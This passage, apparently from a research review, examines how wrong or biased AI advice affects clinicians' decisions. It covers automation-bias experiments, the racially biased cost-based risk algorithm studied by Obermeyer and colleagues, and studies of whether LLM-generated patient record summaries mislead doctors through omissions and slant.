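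Clinicians may trust advice from a colleague as much as advice from an AI system. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. These experiments may therefore partly measure a general tendency to follow advice when uncertain, whether or not it comes from AI.

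The rate also depends on how convincing the errors are, which the researchers decided in most of these experiments. Almost no clinician would abandon a correct judgment because of a recommendation to treat a broken wrist with insulin, but many might for a plausible second-best diagnosis. Researchers who write the errors themselves can therefore produce almost any rate, even unintentionally. Errors from a working model, like those in the pathology experiment, avoid this problem, but the result then applies mainly to that model.

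The difficulty of a case has two opposite effects on how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgment. On harder cases, a clinician makes fewer correct judgments that could be overturned, but she is less sure of the ones she makes. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20% of cases. On easy cases, a doctor might be right 95% of the time and give up 10% of her right answers when the tool contradicts them, which comes to about two harmful reversals per 100 cases. On hard cases, she might be right only half the time but give up 40% of her right answers when contradicted, which comes to four. If she were right only 20% of the time and gave up the same 40%, there would be fewer than two.

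The effort of checking matters as well as difficulty. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify independently.

### What experience and training change

Very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, although the two groups did equally well when it was right. This is strong evidence that experience protects against bad advice, at least for mammograms. The protection seems incomplete, though, because even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

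Experience had a smaller effect in pathology. Rosbach and colleagues grouped participants into four bands, from under five years of experience to over 15. On the scale from 0 to 1, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each band, or about 0.18 from the lowest to the highest. Only two of the 28 participants were in the lowest band, so the experiment is weak evidence about beginners.

Lower reliance doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, because an experienced clinician may also reject more good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a study of rare blood disorders, suggestions from language models improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. The specialists may have ignored useful suggestions, or they may already have known the information in them. When the models gave biased answers, the gains shrank markedly.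 A tool's accuracy therefore seems to matter most for junior doctors, because its advice can help or harm their judgment more.

The pathologists were more confident with AI than without it, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. Confidence may have led them to follow the AI, or agreement with the AI may have made them confident. Either way, a hospital shouldn't assume that a confident doctor has checked the AI's advice or reached the answer independently.

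The effect of training is much less clear. All the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had received 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still misled some of them. The training may still have helped, but the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison, so we can't tell whether they would have lost 15 points or 40.

Training seemed to help in a flight-simulation study that *Check the box!* describes. Participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than an untrained control group. Crews were as prone to the bias as single pilots. A hospital that asks a second doctor to review the same AI suggestion may therefore get less protection than it expects, especially if both doctors see the suggestion before they look at the patient's results. But a cockpit exercise is a weak basis for predicting how well training would work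 for doctors, who may have to apply it months later and to a different tool.

### A design that would give a comparable rate

A better experiment would randomly decide, for each clinician, whether a case appears with right advice, wrong advice or none. Each case would then appear in all three conditions, so differences in difficulty would even out. Comparing answers given with and without advice would show how much wrong advice harms judgment and how much right advice helps. Some clinicians should also judge the same cases twice without advice, a few weeks apart, to measure how often their answers change anyway.

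The wrong advice should come from a real product's mistakes, in roughly the mix that clinicians would encounter, including missing warnings as well as false ones. Researchers should record treatment decisions as well as diagnoses, because the ECG experiment with 105 residents found an effect only on treatment. They should report the share of correct judgments that clinicians abandoned when given wrong advice (1 minus RSR), which describes clinicians' behaviour, and the number of harmful reversals per 100 patients, which describes the risk from using a particular tool.

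The main obstacle to measuring how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgment is the number of readings required. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and clinicians are right 70% of the time alone, only about 3.5 of every 100 cases would combine wrong advice with a correct initial judgment. To observe 200 such cases, researchers would need about 5,700 readings, or 114 from each of 50 clinicians. If the clinicians abandoned their correct judgment in 30% of those 200 cases, the margin of error would still be at least six percentage points either way.

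Researchers can avoid this problem by making a third or a half of the advice wrong, as several of these experiments did. But clinicians who see that many errors have more reason to distrust the advice than they would with a tool that is nearly always right, so such experiments may underestimate how often the more accurate tool's wrong advice would lead clinicians to abandon a correct answer.

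## Whether systematic bias in a score reaches patients' care

A biased score affects a group's care only if clinicians' decisions end up biased too. A researcher can use a hospital's records alone to show that a score is biased, but to show that the bias reaches patients, she also has to find out what clinicians did with the score. Much of the writing on biased algorithms skips this step.

A score is biased if equally sick patients get different scores depending on their group. A difference in average scores between groups doesn't prove bias, because one group may be sicker.

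### How predicting cost disadvantaged Black patients

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex medical needs. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined its use at one academic medical centre. As Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains, a score at or above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and one from the 55th to the 96th flagged the patient for possible enrolment, depending on the doctor's input. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

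The programme was for patients with the greatest medical need, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost reflects need, since sick people generally use more care, but it also reflects access to care, which differs among equally sick patients. Black patients in the US tend to incur lower costs than equally ill white patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* calls this problem label bias, because the label (the outcome an algorithm learns to predict) is a distorted measure of the outcome that matters.

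Suppose that each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a white patient's costs and $1,600 to a Black patient's. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly would then give these figures:

| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost, white patient | Predicted cost, Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,800 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,400 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $8,000 |

If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, a white patient qualifies with four conditions but a Black patient needs five. Predicted cost here is the number of conditions multiplied by the cost per condition, so a Black patient has 1.25 times as many conditions ($2,000 ÷ $1,600) as a white patient with the same score. By the same reasoning, the 26% gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found would mean that each condition added about 21% less to a Black patient's costs than to a white patient's. Real costs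 don't rise by the same amount with each condition, so the 21% figure is only a rough guide.

Every prediction in the table is correct, so a hospital that compared predicted costs with actual costs would find nothing wrong. Removing race from the inputs wouldn't help much, because a patient's past bills already reflect how much care she was able to get. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* cites this case as an example of how algorithms can perpetuate disparities without explicitly using race.

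Extra inputs can make the bias worse. For example, the distance from a patient's home to the nearest clinic might help predict her spending but do little to help predict how ill she is. An algorithm that used it would then give lower scores to people who live far from care.

The number of recorded illnesses is also an imperfect measure of need. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so the true gap in health at the same score could be larger than 26%.

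Obermeyer and colleagues simulated how many Black patients a fairer score would have selected. They replaced patients just above the threshold with less healthy Black patients from below it until the patients on the margin were equally healthy, according to NIHCM, a US healthcare research foundation. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 18% to 47%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *healthcare prediction algorithm found be biased against blacks*. The simulation shows how biased the score was, but not who actually got into the programme.

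### Whether doctors corrected the score

Doctors could undo some of the bias, for example by enrolling a patient with a middling score if they knew she often went without treatment. But the software didn't prompt doctors to consider anyone below the 55th percentile, so patients whose scores were far too low were likely to go unnoticed.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled with those who would have enrolled under four simulated rules:

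| How the programme chose patients | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, with doctors' input | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores, at the actual enrolment rate for each score | 18.3% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

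If doctors had considered only the score, about 18.3% of enrolled patients would have been Black. The actual figure was 0.9 percentage points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. If doctors had picked the sickest patients at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%, or 8.6 points higher. Doctors' actual choices therefore closed at most about a tenth of that gap. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, far less than an algorithm with a better target would have.

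Black patients were underrepresented in the programme relative to how sick they were, but not relative to their 11.9% share of the whole sample. A hospital that looked only at their share of places might therefore have thought the programme favoured them.

This is good evidence that the bias reached patients' care, because it comes from real enrolment decisions. It is weaker evidence of automation bias. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as patients' insurance and which practice they attended, so doctors may not have been free to choose the sickest patients. The study also had no comparison group of doctors working without the score, who might have enrolled even fewer Black patients. It shows that doctors mostly failed to remove the bias, but not that the score changed their judgment.

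Later accounts sometimes fill this gap by guessing what the doctors knew. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that they may not have realised that a Black patient's low score could reflect a lack of past treatment. That is plausible, but doctors who did realise this would still have had to work out how much to adjust each score. The remedy also depends on the explanation. Training might help doctors who don't know about the bias, but not those who know and can't get their patients into the programme.

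### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023, tested whether a biased signal changes clinicians' judgment. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital inpatients. They assessed written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a life-threatening breathing problem whose cause can be hard to identify.

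Each clinician received nine cases with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For every case, the clinician judged separately whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was responsible. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy, the next six included predictions from an AI model, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI predictions came from standard models and three from biased ones, according to Physician's Weekly (2023).

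To create the bias, the researchers trained models to rely on information that shouldn't have decided the diagnosis. One model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. A model can also learn such a shortcut by accident. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gave the example of a model trained on records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model could learn to treat being female as a sign of lower risk of heart failure.

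The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see each prediction with an explanation, a heatmap that coloured the areas of the X-ray the model had used. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
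| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

Biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy much more than standard ones raised it. Suppose a hospital bought a tool that worked like the standard model for patients under 80 and like the biased model for everyone else. If clinicians would otherwise diagnose both groups equally well, the tool would make their accuracy about 14 percentage points lower for the older group. With heatmaps, the gap would still be between 13 and 14 points.

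The biased model reduced clinicians' correct judgments by about 15% (11.3 of 73.0 points), on the scale used for the other experiments on wrong advice. This is far below the losses of a third or more in most of those experiments, but the effect on some judgments may have been larger than the average. Each case involved three judgments, and a model biased towards pneumonia may have misled clinicians about only one of them. If the whole loss fell on a third of the judgments, accuracy on those would have dropped by about 34 points, or 46% of the correct ones.

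Most of the decline came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed more diseases that their patients didn't have. The cost-based algorithm instead made sick patients look less needy. Clinicians may respond differently to false reassurance, particularly if a low score means that they never look at the patient. The experiment is therefore better evidence about overdiagnosis than about the kind of neglect that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

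### Why the heatmaps didn't help

When a model had based its prediction on age, the heatmap highlighted features such as low bone density, which is common in people over 80 but irrelevant to whether they have pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team thought these explanations were obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. With the biased models, clinicians who saw the heatmaps did only about two points better than those who didn't, and the difference was not significant.

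To recognise the bias from a heatmap, a clinician has to know that the colours mark what influenced the prediction, and notice that they cover bone when she would expect them to cover lung. She also has to guess that the model is using bone density to estimate age, and age to predict pneumonia. If she misses any of these steps, she may see only a coloured X-ray that appears to show that the prediction was based on the patient's chest.

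The clinicians also had little chance to discover the bias through experience. Each saw only three biased predictions and three standard ones, and they had no patients to follow up. In a hospital, they might eventually notice that the software rates pneumonia as likely in almost every patient over 80. But the high share of biased predictions in the study should have made them wary. The researchers acknowledge that a web-based survey differs from clinical work, and that their participants were younger than average.

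Jabbour and colleagues showed that clinicians follow biased predictions, but they didn't set out to compare how clinicians treat two groups of patients in the same situation. Adam and colleagues made that comparison in their hotline experiment and found that a biased model created a racial disparity when clinicians received its output as a recommendation.

### Fair advice for different patients

Identical advice could still lead to unequal care if doctors accept it more readily for some patients than for others. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this on 50 US physicians. Each watched a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt unusually tired and slightly short of breath after a walk. The script was the same, but 25 physicians saw a white man and 25 saw a Black woman.

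The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about how urgent the case was, how much risk the patient faced and which treatments to use. After answering each question, they could change their answer with help from GPT-4. They all read the same prepared response for the first two questions and could ask GPT-4 anything they liked for the other two.

| Average score | White man | Black woman | Difference |
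|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4 | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| After GPT-4 | 65% | 80% | 15 points |
| Improvement | 18 points | 18 points | About 0 |

Much of the improvement came from the first question. The right answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but only 12% of physicians in each group chose it at first. Most preferred to arrange a stress test within two or three days.

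The physicians improved by almost exactly the same amount in both groups, and there was no statistical evidence that the effect of GPT-4 depended on which patient they saw (p = 0.88). Goh and colleagues concluded that AI can improve decisions "without introducing or exacerbating demographic biases" in this scenario.

However, the trial didn't test what happens when the AI is biased, so it can't show whether physicians would resist unfair advice. The researchers queried GPT-4 repeatedly, with and without the patient's race and gender, and its suggestions stayed much the same. For the first two questions, every physician saw identical advice. The trial can therefore show whether physicians apply fair advice unequally.

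The trial was also too small to detect anything but a large difference between the groups. If individual physicians' improvements typically varied by about one question out of four, the margin of error for that difference would be about 14 percentage points either way. GPT-4 could then have helped one group by 10 points more than the other without the trial reliably detecting it.

Race and sex changed together, so the trial can't separate their effects. If physicians were more willing to accept advice about Black patients than white ones, but less willing to accept advice about women than men, the two tendencies could cancel out. The researchers also used a single case, with a different actor for each patient, so differences in the actors' performances could have affected the scores.

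The physicians did better for the Black woman even before they saw GPT-4's advice, although an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because someone was watching them on a video call. GPT-4's advice raised both groups' scores but left the difference between them almost unchanged.

### Bias in language models

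It is uncertain whether language models give biased medical advice. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias, with mixed results. In one, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups, but in another, its diagnostic accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups.

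A model's answers may also depend on how the prompt conveys the patient's identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tests whether models rate patients' pain differently, or recommend strong opioids to some patients more often than others. The researchers vary the patient's race and sex and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Some prompts state the patient's identity outright, while others only hint at it through a name. The researchers predicted that stated labels would make no difference but that names might reveal a bias against non-white patients, especially Black and Hispanic ones.

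If that prediction is right, tests that only state a patient's race could miss a bias that appears when a model reads an ordinary medical record, which contains a name, an address and other clues to race. Goh and colleagues checked GPT-4 using stated race and gender, so their results don't rule this out. When the team repeated the chest-pain prompts in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. Because models change, a hospital would have to repeat a fairness check after each update.

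All these tests examine the models' output. If a model recommends opioids less often for one group, the effect on patients depends on whether doctors follow its recommendations. A doctor who can see that a patient is in severe pain may ignore the recommendation, or she may take it as support for a doubt she already had.

### What happens after a correction

Developers can reduce a score's bias by changing what it predicts. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that racial bias fell significantly when Obermeyer's team trained algorithms to predict avoidable costs or the number of chronic conditions that needed treatment in a year. The team then worked with the developer on the problem, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer also called on developers to check whether an algorithm's predictions are equally accurate for different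 groups before using it on patients. This check would have to compare the predictions with patients' health, because the original algorithm could have passed a test based on cost.

Researchers judged these alternatives by how much sicker Black patients still were than white patients with the same score. This measures how much the score improved, but the effect on care would depend on how closely doctors followed the new score. Doctors had undone little of the original bias, so a better algorithm could have made a large difference if they followed its scores as closely as the old ones.

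Other corrections change how clinicians interpret a test. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes how an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that race and ethnicity should not affect the interpretation of lung function results. The panel was responding to the underdiagnosis of lung disease in Black patients. The older method compared Black patients with a lower expected result, which could make damaged lungs look healthy.

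In an invented example, a Black woman can breathe out 2.4 litres of air. If the expected amount for someone of her age and height is 3.1 litres, she reaches 77% of it, below a cut-off of 80%. If the laboratory lowers the expected amount to 2.7 litres because she is Black, she reaches 89% and her result looks normal. If the laboratory stopped adjusting for race, its report would mark her result as low even though her lungs hadn't changed.

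Researchers could find out how much the label matters by comparing the follow-up tests and treatment that patients with the same measurements received before and after a correction like this. If more Black patients whose results were newly marked as low got further tests, while little changed for other patients, the label probably made the difference. If nothing changed, doctors may have been ignoring the label all along, or may not have trusted the new one.

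Fixing a biased score could also take time to improve care, because doctors who have learned from it which patients tend to be high risk may keep some of that bias. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) studied advice from an AI system with class imbalance, meaning some conditions were much more common than others in its training data. It found that the imbalance made people's reliance on the AI less appropriate. Combined with people's own tendency to neglect how common a condition is, the imbalance also increasingly influenced their decisions even before they saw the AI's advice. The scenarios were fictitious, so the results only hint at how clinicians would behave.

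A hospital can withhold a model's least certain predictions instead of correcting the model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with clinicians, reports that this reduced the harm from automation bias but led to more false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition the patient has. This could make care unequal if the model's predictions are least certain for a group that was rare in its training data. The hospital would then withhold more predictions for that group, and those patients might have most of the extra missed diagnoses.

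### Testing the score and the decisions together

To show that a score is biased and that clinicians pass the bias on, researchers would have to follow the same patients from score to decision. They would first have to measure patients' need for care in a way that doesn't depend on their access to it. Costs clearly depend on access, and recorded diagnoses may too. Better measures would be blood tests and examinations that every patient in the study gets, or a review by doctors who can't see the patient's race or score.

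The researchers would then compare decisions for equally sick patients under three conditions: the existing score, a corrected score and no score. The last would show whether the software created the disparity or merely failed to remove one that clinicians would have produced anyway. With both scores, they could calculate how much of the bias clinicians pass on:

share passed on = fall in the decision gap after the correction ÷ fall expected if clinicians always followed the score

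Suppose that if clinicians always followed the existing score, they would enrol 30% of white patients and 20% of equally sick Black patients, and that if they always followed a corrected score, they would enrol 30% of both. Switching scores would then reduce the gap by 10 percentage points. If the actual gap falls by 7 points after the switch, from 8 to 1, clinicians had been passing on 70% of the bias. If clinicians without any score would have produced a gap of 6 points, the biased score had added only 2 points to the gap.

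It would be hard to justify randomly giving patients a score that the hospital knows is biased. But hospitals often introduce new software one site at a time, so researchers could randomise the order in which sites get the corrected score. Sites still waiting for it would provide the comparison, and every patient group would eventually get it. The study should also continue for months, since clinicians may learn to trust or distrust a score as they use it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for designing such experiments.

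Finding enough patients would be a serious obstacle. If the existing score leads to enrolment of 30% of white patients and 25% of equally sick Black patients, and the correction closes the gap completely, researchers would need about 10,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is about 2,500 white and 2,500 Black patients before the correction, and the same numbers after it. They would need more if patients at the same hospital tend to get similar treatment. Few hospitals have that many suitable patients from a minority group, so several would probably have to pool their data.

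## Whether generated summaries steer decisions without recommending anything

Researchers can test a risk score by comparing it with how sick patients turn out to be. A summary of a patient's record is harder to test because it makes no predictions or recommendations. But a doctor who hasn't read the record gets most of what she knows about the patient's past from the summary, so it affects which diagnoses she considers. A trial registration that Syfrah (2026) reproduces nevertheless describes Epic's chart summary tool as one that "does not provide clinical decision support".

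### Two accurate summaries of one record

Suppose an 81-year-old man arrives at an emergency department confused. His record contains several hundred notes, so the doctor asks the software for a summary. It might produce either of these:

| Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|
| 81-year-old man, confused since yesterday. Two admissions last year for confusion caused by urinary infections. Long-term urinary catheter. Temperature 37.7°C. Urine test positive for bacteria. | 81-year-old man, confused since yesterday. Fell ten days ago and hit his head. Takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. Headaches since the weekend, according to his wife. |

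Every statement in both summaries is true. A doctor who reads A will probably suspect another urinary infection and prescribe antibiotics. If she reads B, she will probably worry about bleeding around the brain and order a head scan.

These summaries differ in which facts they include, but the order of the facts could matter too. Even if a longer summary included everything in both, a doctor who reads about the infections first may anchor on them and pay little attention to a fall in the last line. Emphasis and wording can also change her impression. "Minor fall" sounds less worrying than "fell and hit his head", and "according to his wife" makes the headaches sound less certain.

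In a 2024 JAMA Viewpoint, Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan argued that there are many ways to summarise a record accurately, and that differences in length, organisation and tone could all affect how a clinician interprets it. They tested this by asking ChatGPT to summarise a few de-identified clinical documents. According to EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*, the same prompt and the same documents produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the patient's history.

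When Goodman and colleagues asked for a summary of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions, the result also changed depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or about pneumonia. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may therefore get a summary that makes pneumonia look more likely, and take it as independent support for the diagnosis. In another test, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the model wrongly added "fever", which could be enough to persuade a doctor that the patient has pneumonia.

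These demonstrations used only a few documents, and no doctors made decisions from the summaries. They show that the text varies, and Goodman and colleagues called for clinical studies to find out how much that variation affects patients.

### Why an omission is harder to notice than a false statement

If summary A gave the man's temperature as 39.7°C, the doctor could compare it with his chart, but nothing in A would make her look for a fall. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) explain in *OmitEHR* that a reader can check each claim in a summary against the record, but has no fixed list to check for omissions. To find them, she has to go through the record, decide which facts matter and then see whether the summary includes them. Summary A makes about five claims, while the 5,000 hospital admissions that Lin and colleagues studied had an average of about 580 sentences of notes each.

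Lin and colleagues built software to find omissions in AI-generated summaries. It learned from old discharge summaries which kinds of sentence doctors usually include, and it lists sentences of those kinds that are missing from a new summary. They tested it on summaries of 25 admissions written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two clinicians reviewed the software's top ten suggestions for each summary, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful omissions. But any summary has to leave out most of the record, and many of these omissions may not have changed anyone's treatment.

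Even clinicians who are looking for omissions miss many. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to compare AI-generated summaries with the original documents, highlight important content that was missing and edit the summary, which took about 11 minutes per document. Without help, the clinicians found an average of 50.4% of the omissions that GPT-5 had identified. One found 20% and another found 70%. When software pointed out likely omissions, the share they highlighted themselves rose to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance.

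Some of the missed omissions probably reflect disagreement about what matters, because only about 15% of the sentences the clinicians highlighted were on GPT-5's list. The three clinicians were also co-authors of the paper. But they knew they were looking for omissions and had time to do it, so a doctor reading a summary between patients would probably find fewer.

Links to the original notes, like the citations in CORA's answers, don't solve this problem, because a fact the model left out has no link.

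### Summaries that favour one group

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* shows that a summary's slant can also be systematic. According to *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, the researcher, Rickman, took 617 real long-term care records, changed only the pronouns and other gendered words, and had the same model summarise both versions.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman reports that Google's Gemma model described men's problems more directly than women's. A typical phrase was "he is disabled" for a man and "she has health needs" for a woman. Gemma's summaries also mentioned physical and mental health more often for men. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Someone deciding how much home help to provide could conclude from Gemma's summaries that the woman needed less. Rickman compared only the texts,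 so this effect on care is plausible but untested.

A model can also pass on a slant already in the notes. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* reports that 1 in 40 hospital admission notes contained stigmatising language about diabetes, substance use or chronic pain, and that it was more common in notes about Black patients than about white patients. A summary that repeated this language would spread it to readers who might never have opened the original note. A model could instead replace it with neutral wording, which would make the summary fairer than the record.

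### Errors that physicians found

Before introducing an early version of Epic's summary tool, UC San Diego Health had ten physicians try it on recent patients' records in a test environment. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, sorted the physicians' comments on 147 summaries. There were 71 favourable comments about accurate or relevant content, while 46 comments were about missing information, 20 about confusing content and five about false statements. One summary didn't mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes the tool had summarised.

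These counts reflect only what the physicians chose to comment on, so they are not error rates. If omissions are harder to notice than false statements, the true difference may be larger than 46 to five. The tool was primitive by current standards. It used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only about 6,000 words at a time, including its own answer. One physician complained that this had limited a summary to two notes. Newer models can take in far more of the record, which should prevent some omissions, but a summary still includes only part of it.

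One of the five false statements concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. A cardiology note described a patient's stenosis as severe, but the summary described it as moderate. Doctors usually monitor moderate stenosis but often consider replacing the valve when it is severe. A doctor could find the mistake by opening the note, but "moderate" is plausible, so she has no particular reason to look.

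*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study at NYU Langone Health, tested whether doctors would correct such errors. The researchers collected two accounts of each of 100 hospital stays, one by a physician and one by a language model. Ten residents spent ten minutes on a patient's record and three minutes editing each account, without knowing whether a physician or the model had written it. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions and found that the model's were more complete but contained more invented statements.

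Small warned in an interview for *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. The residents didn't know which accounts the model had written, so they can't have deferred to it because it was a machine. They may have trusted fluent writing whatever its source. The model's text may also have needed less work, and three minutes may have been too short to find the fabrications that remained. NYU Langone has since linked every fact in its AI-generated summaries to the original note.

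The most reassuring results come from a ten-week Stanford pilot described in TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Every night, an AI system drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays and emailed them to the physicians in charge. The pilot covered 384 discharges, and physicians used the AI's text in 57% of them. In feedback on 100 summaries, physicians reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented information in only two. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm even without editing. They thought one was likely to cause moderate harm, but two investigators who reviewed it disagreed.

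The 100 summaries weren't a random sample. Physicians gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they used and only 7% of those they didn't, so the sample may have included too few of the worst ones. The physicians also knew the patients, which made omissions easier to spot. Some of the omitted information concerned competing diagnoses or diagnostic uncertainty. The hospital physician can add this information from memory, but if she doesn't, a family doctor who reads the summary a week later may not realise that the diagnosis was in doubt.

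### The case for summaries

Doctors also miss things when they read records themselves, often because they have too little time. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors took a median of about seven minutes to read a simulated primary-care record of ten consultations, which is most of a standard ten-minute appointment in UK general practice.

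For this study, seven primary-care doctors wrote 70 simulated records. GPT-4 and one of the doctors each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated the summaries. GPT-4's summaries were less likely to omit important information, and raters noted about as many inaccuracies in them (11) as in the doctors' (12). But the doctors' summaries scored slightly higher overall (7.39 out of 10 against 7.00). GPT-4 included more information that the raters thought unnecessary, which can also hide an important fact. The raters weren't supposed to know who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI may have influenced their scores.

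A summary can describe a treatment correctly and still mislead. GPT-4 wrote in one summary that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control", but the doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose. The next doctor to read the summary might think the diabetes was getting worse and add another drug.

The NYU physicians found the model's summaries more complete than their colleagues', but reviewers at the University of California, San Francisco, found the opposite in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025). In that study, 22 physicians assessed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them. They rated the model's summaries similar in overall quality to the physicians', but less comprehensive and more likely to contain errors, and rated their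 potential for harm as low.

There is also some evidence that summaries improve doctors' plans. Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes*, randomly assigned 93 physicians in Norway to one of three versions of a digital record. The first had notes from a single source, the second had notes from several sources, and the third added summaries and visual displays to the second. The physicians read three real cases of patients with complex needs, then wrote a summary and a care plan for each. Experts had already set the criteria for judging their work.

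Physicians with notes from several sources did no better than those with notes from one (difference 0.5 points, 95% confidence interval −2.3 to 3.3). Those who also had summaries and visual displays scored 6.5 points higher than physicians with the same notes alone (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 9.8), and took no longer. This suggests that doctors need help finding the important information more than they need extra notes.

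The trial has so far appeared only as a preprint. It tested summaries and visual displays together, so either could have caused the improvement. The score also covered the physicians' own summaries, which are easier to write with a generated summary on the screen. The trial compared physicians with and without generated summaries, so it can't show whether a slanted summary would have led to worse plans.

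An imperfect summary can still help. Suppose doctors who skim the record miss a decisive fact in 6 of every 100 patients. If the summary omits such a fact in only 4, and the doctor discovers it in one of them by talking to the family, she will miss 3. But doctors who skim the record do so differently, so a colleague may notice what she overlooked. If everyone on the ward reads the same summary, they may all miss the same fact and take much longer to discover the mistake.

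### From the summary to the decision

Most of these studies measured the quality of the summaries, not their effect on decisions. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* by testing how physicians used summaries. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about the history of each of eight patients with heart failure, using either the record alone or the record and an AI-generated summary. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. They were about as accurate with a summary (86.7%) as without one (88.1%), and not significantly faster.

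This shows that physicians will often use a summary without opening the record, and that they can do so without giving more wrong answers. But the physicians knew from the questions which facts to look for, whereas in practice a doctor has to think of the questions herself. If someone had asked the doctor in the emergency department whether the confused man had fallen recently, she would have noticed that the answer wasn't in summary A and opened his record.

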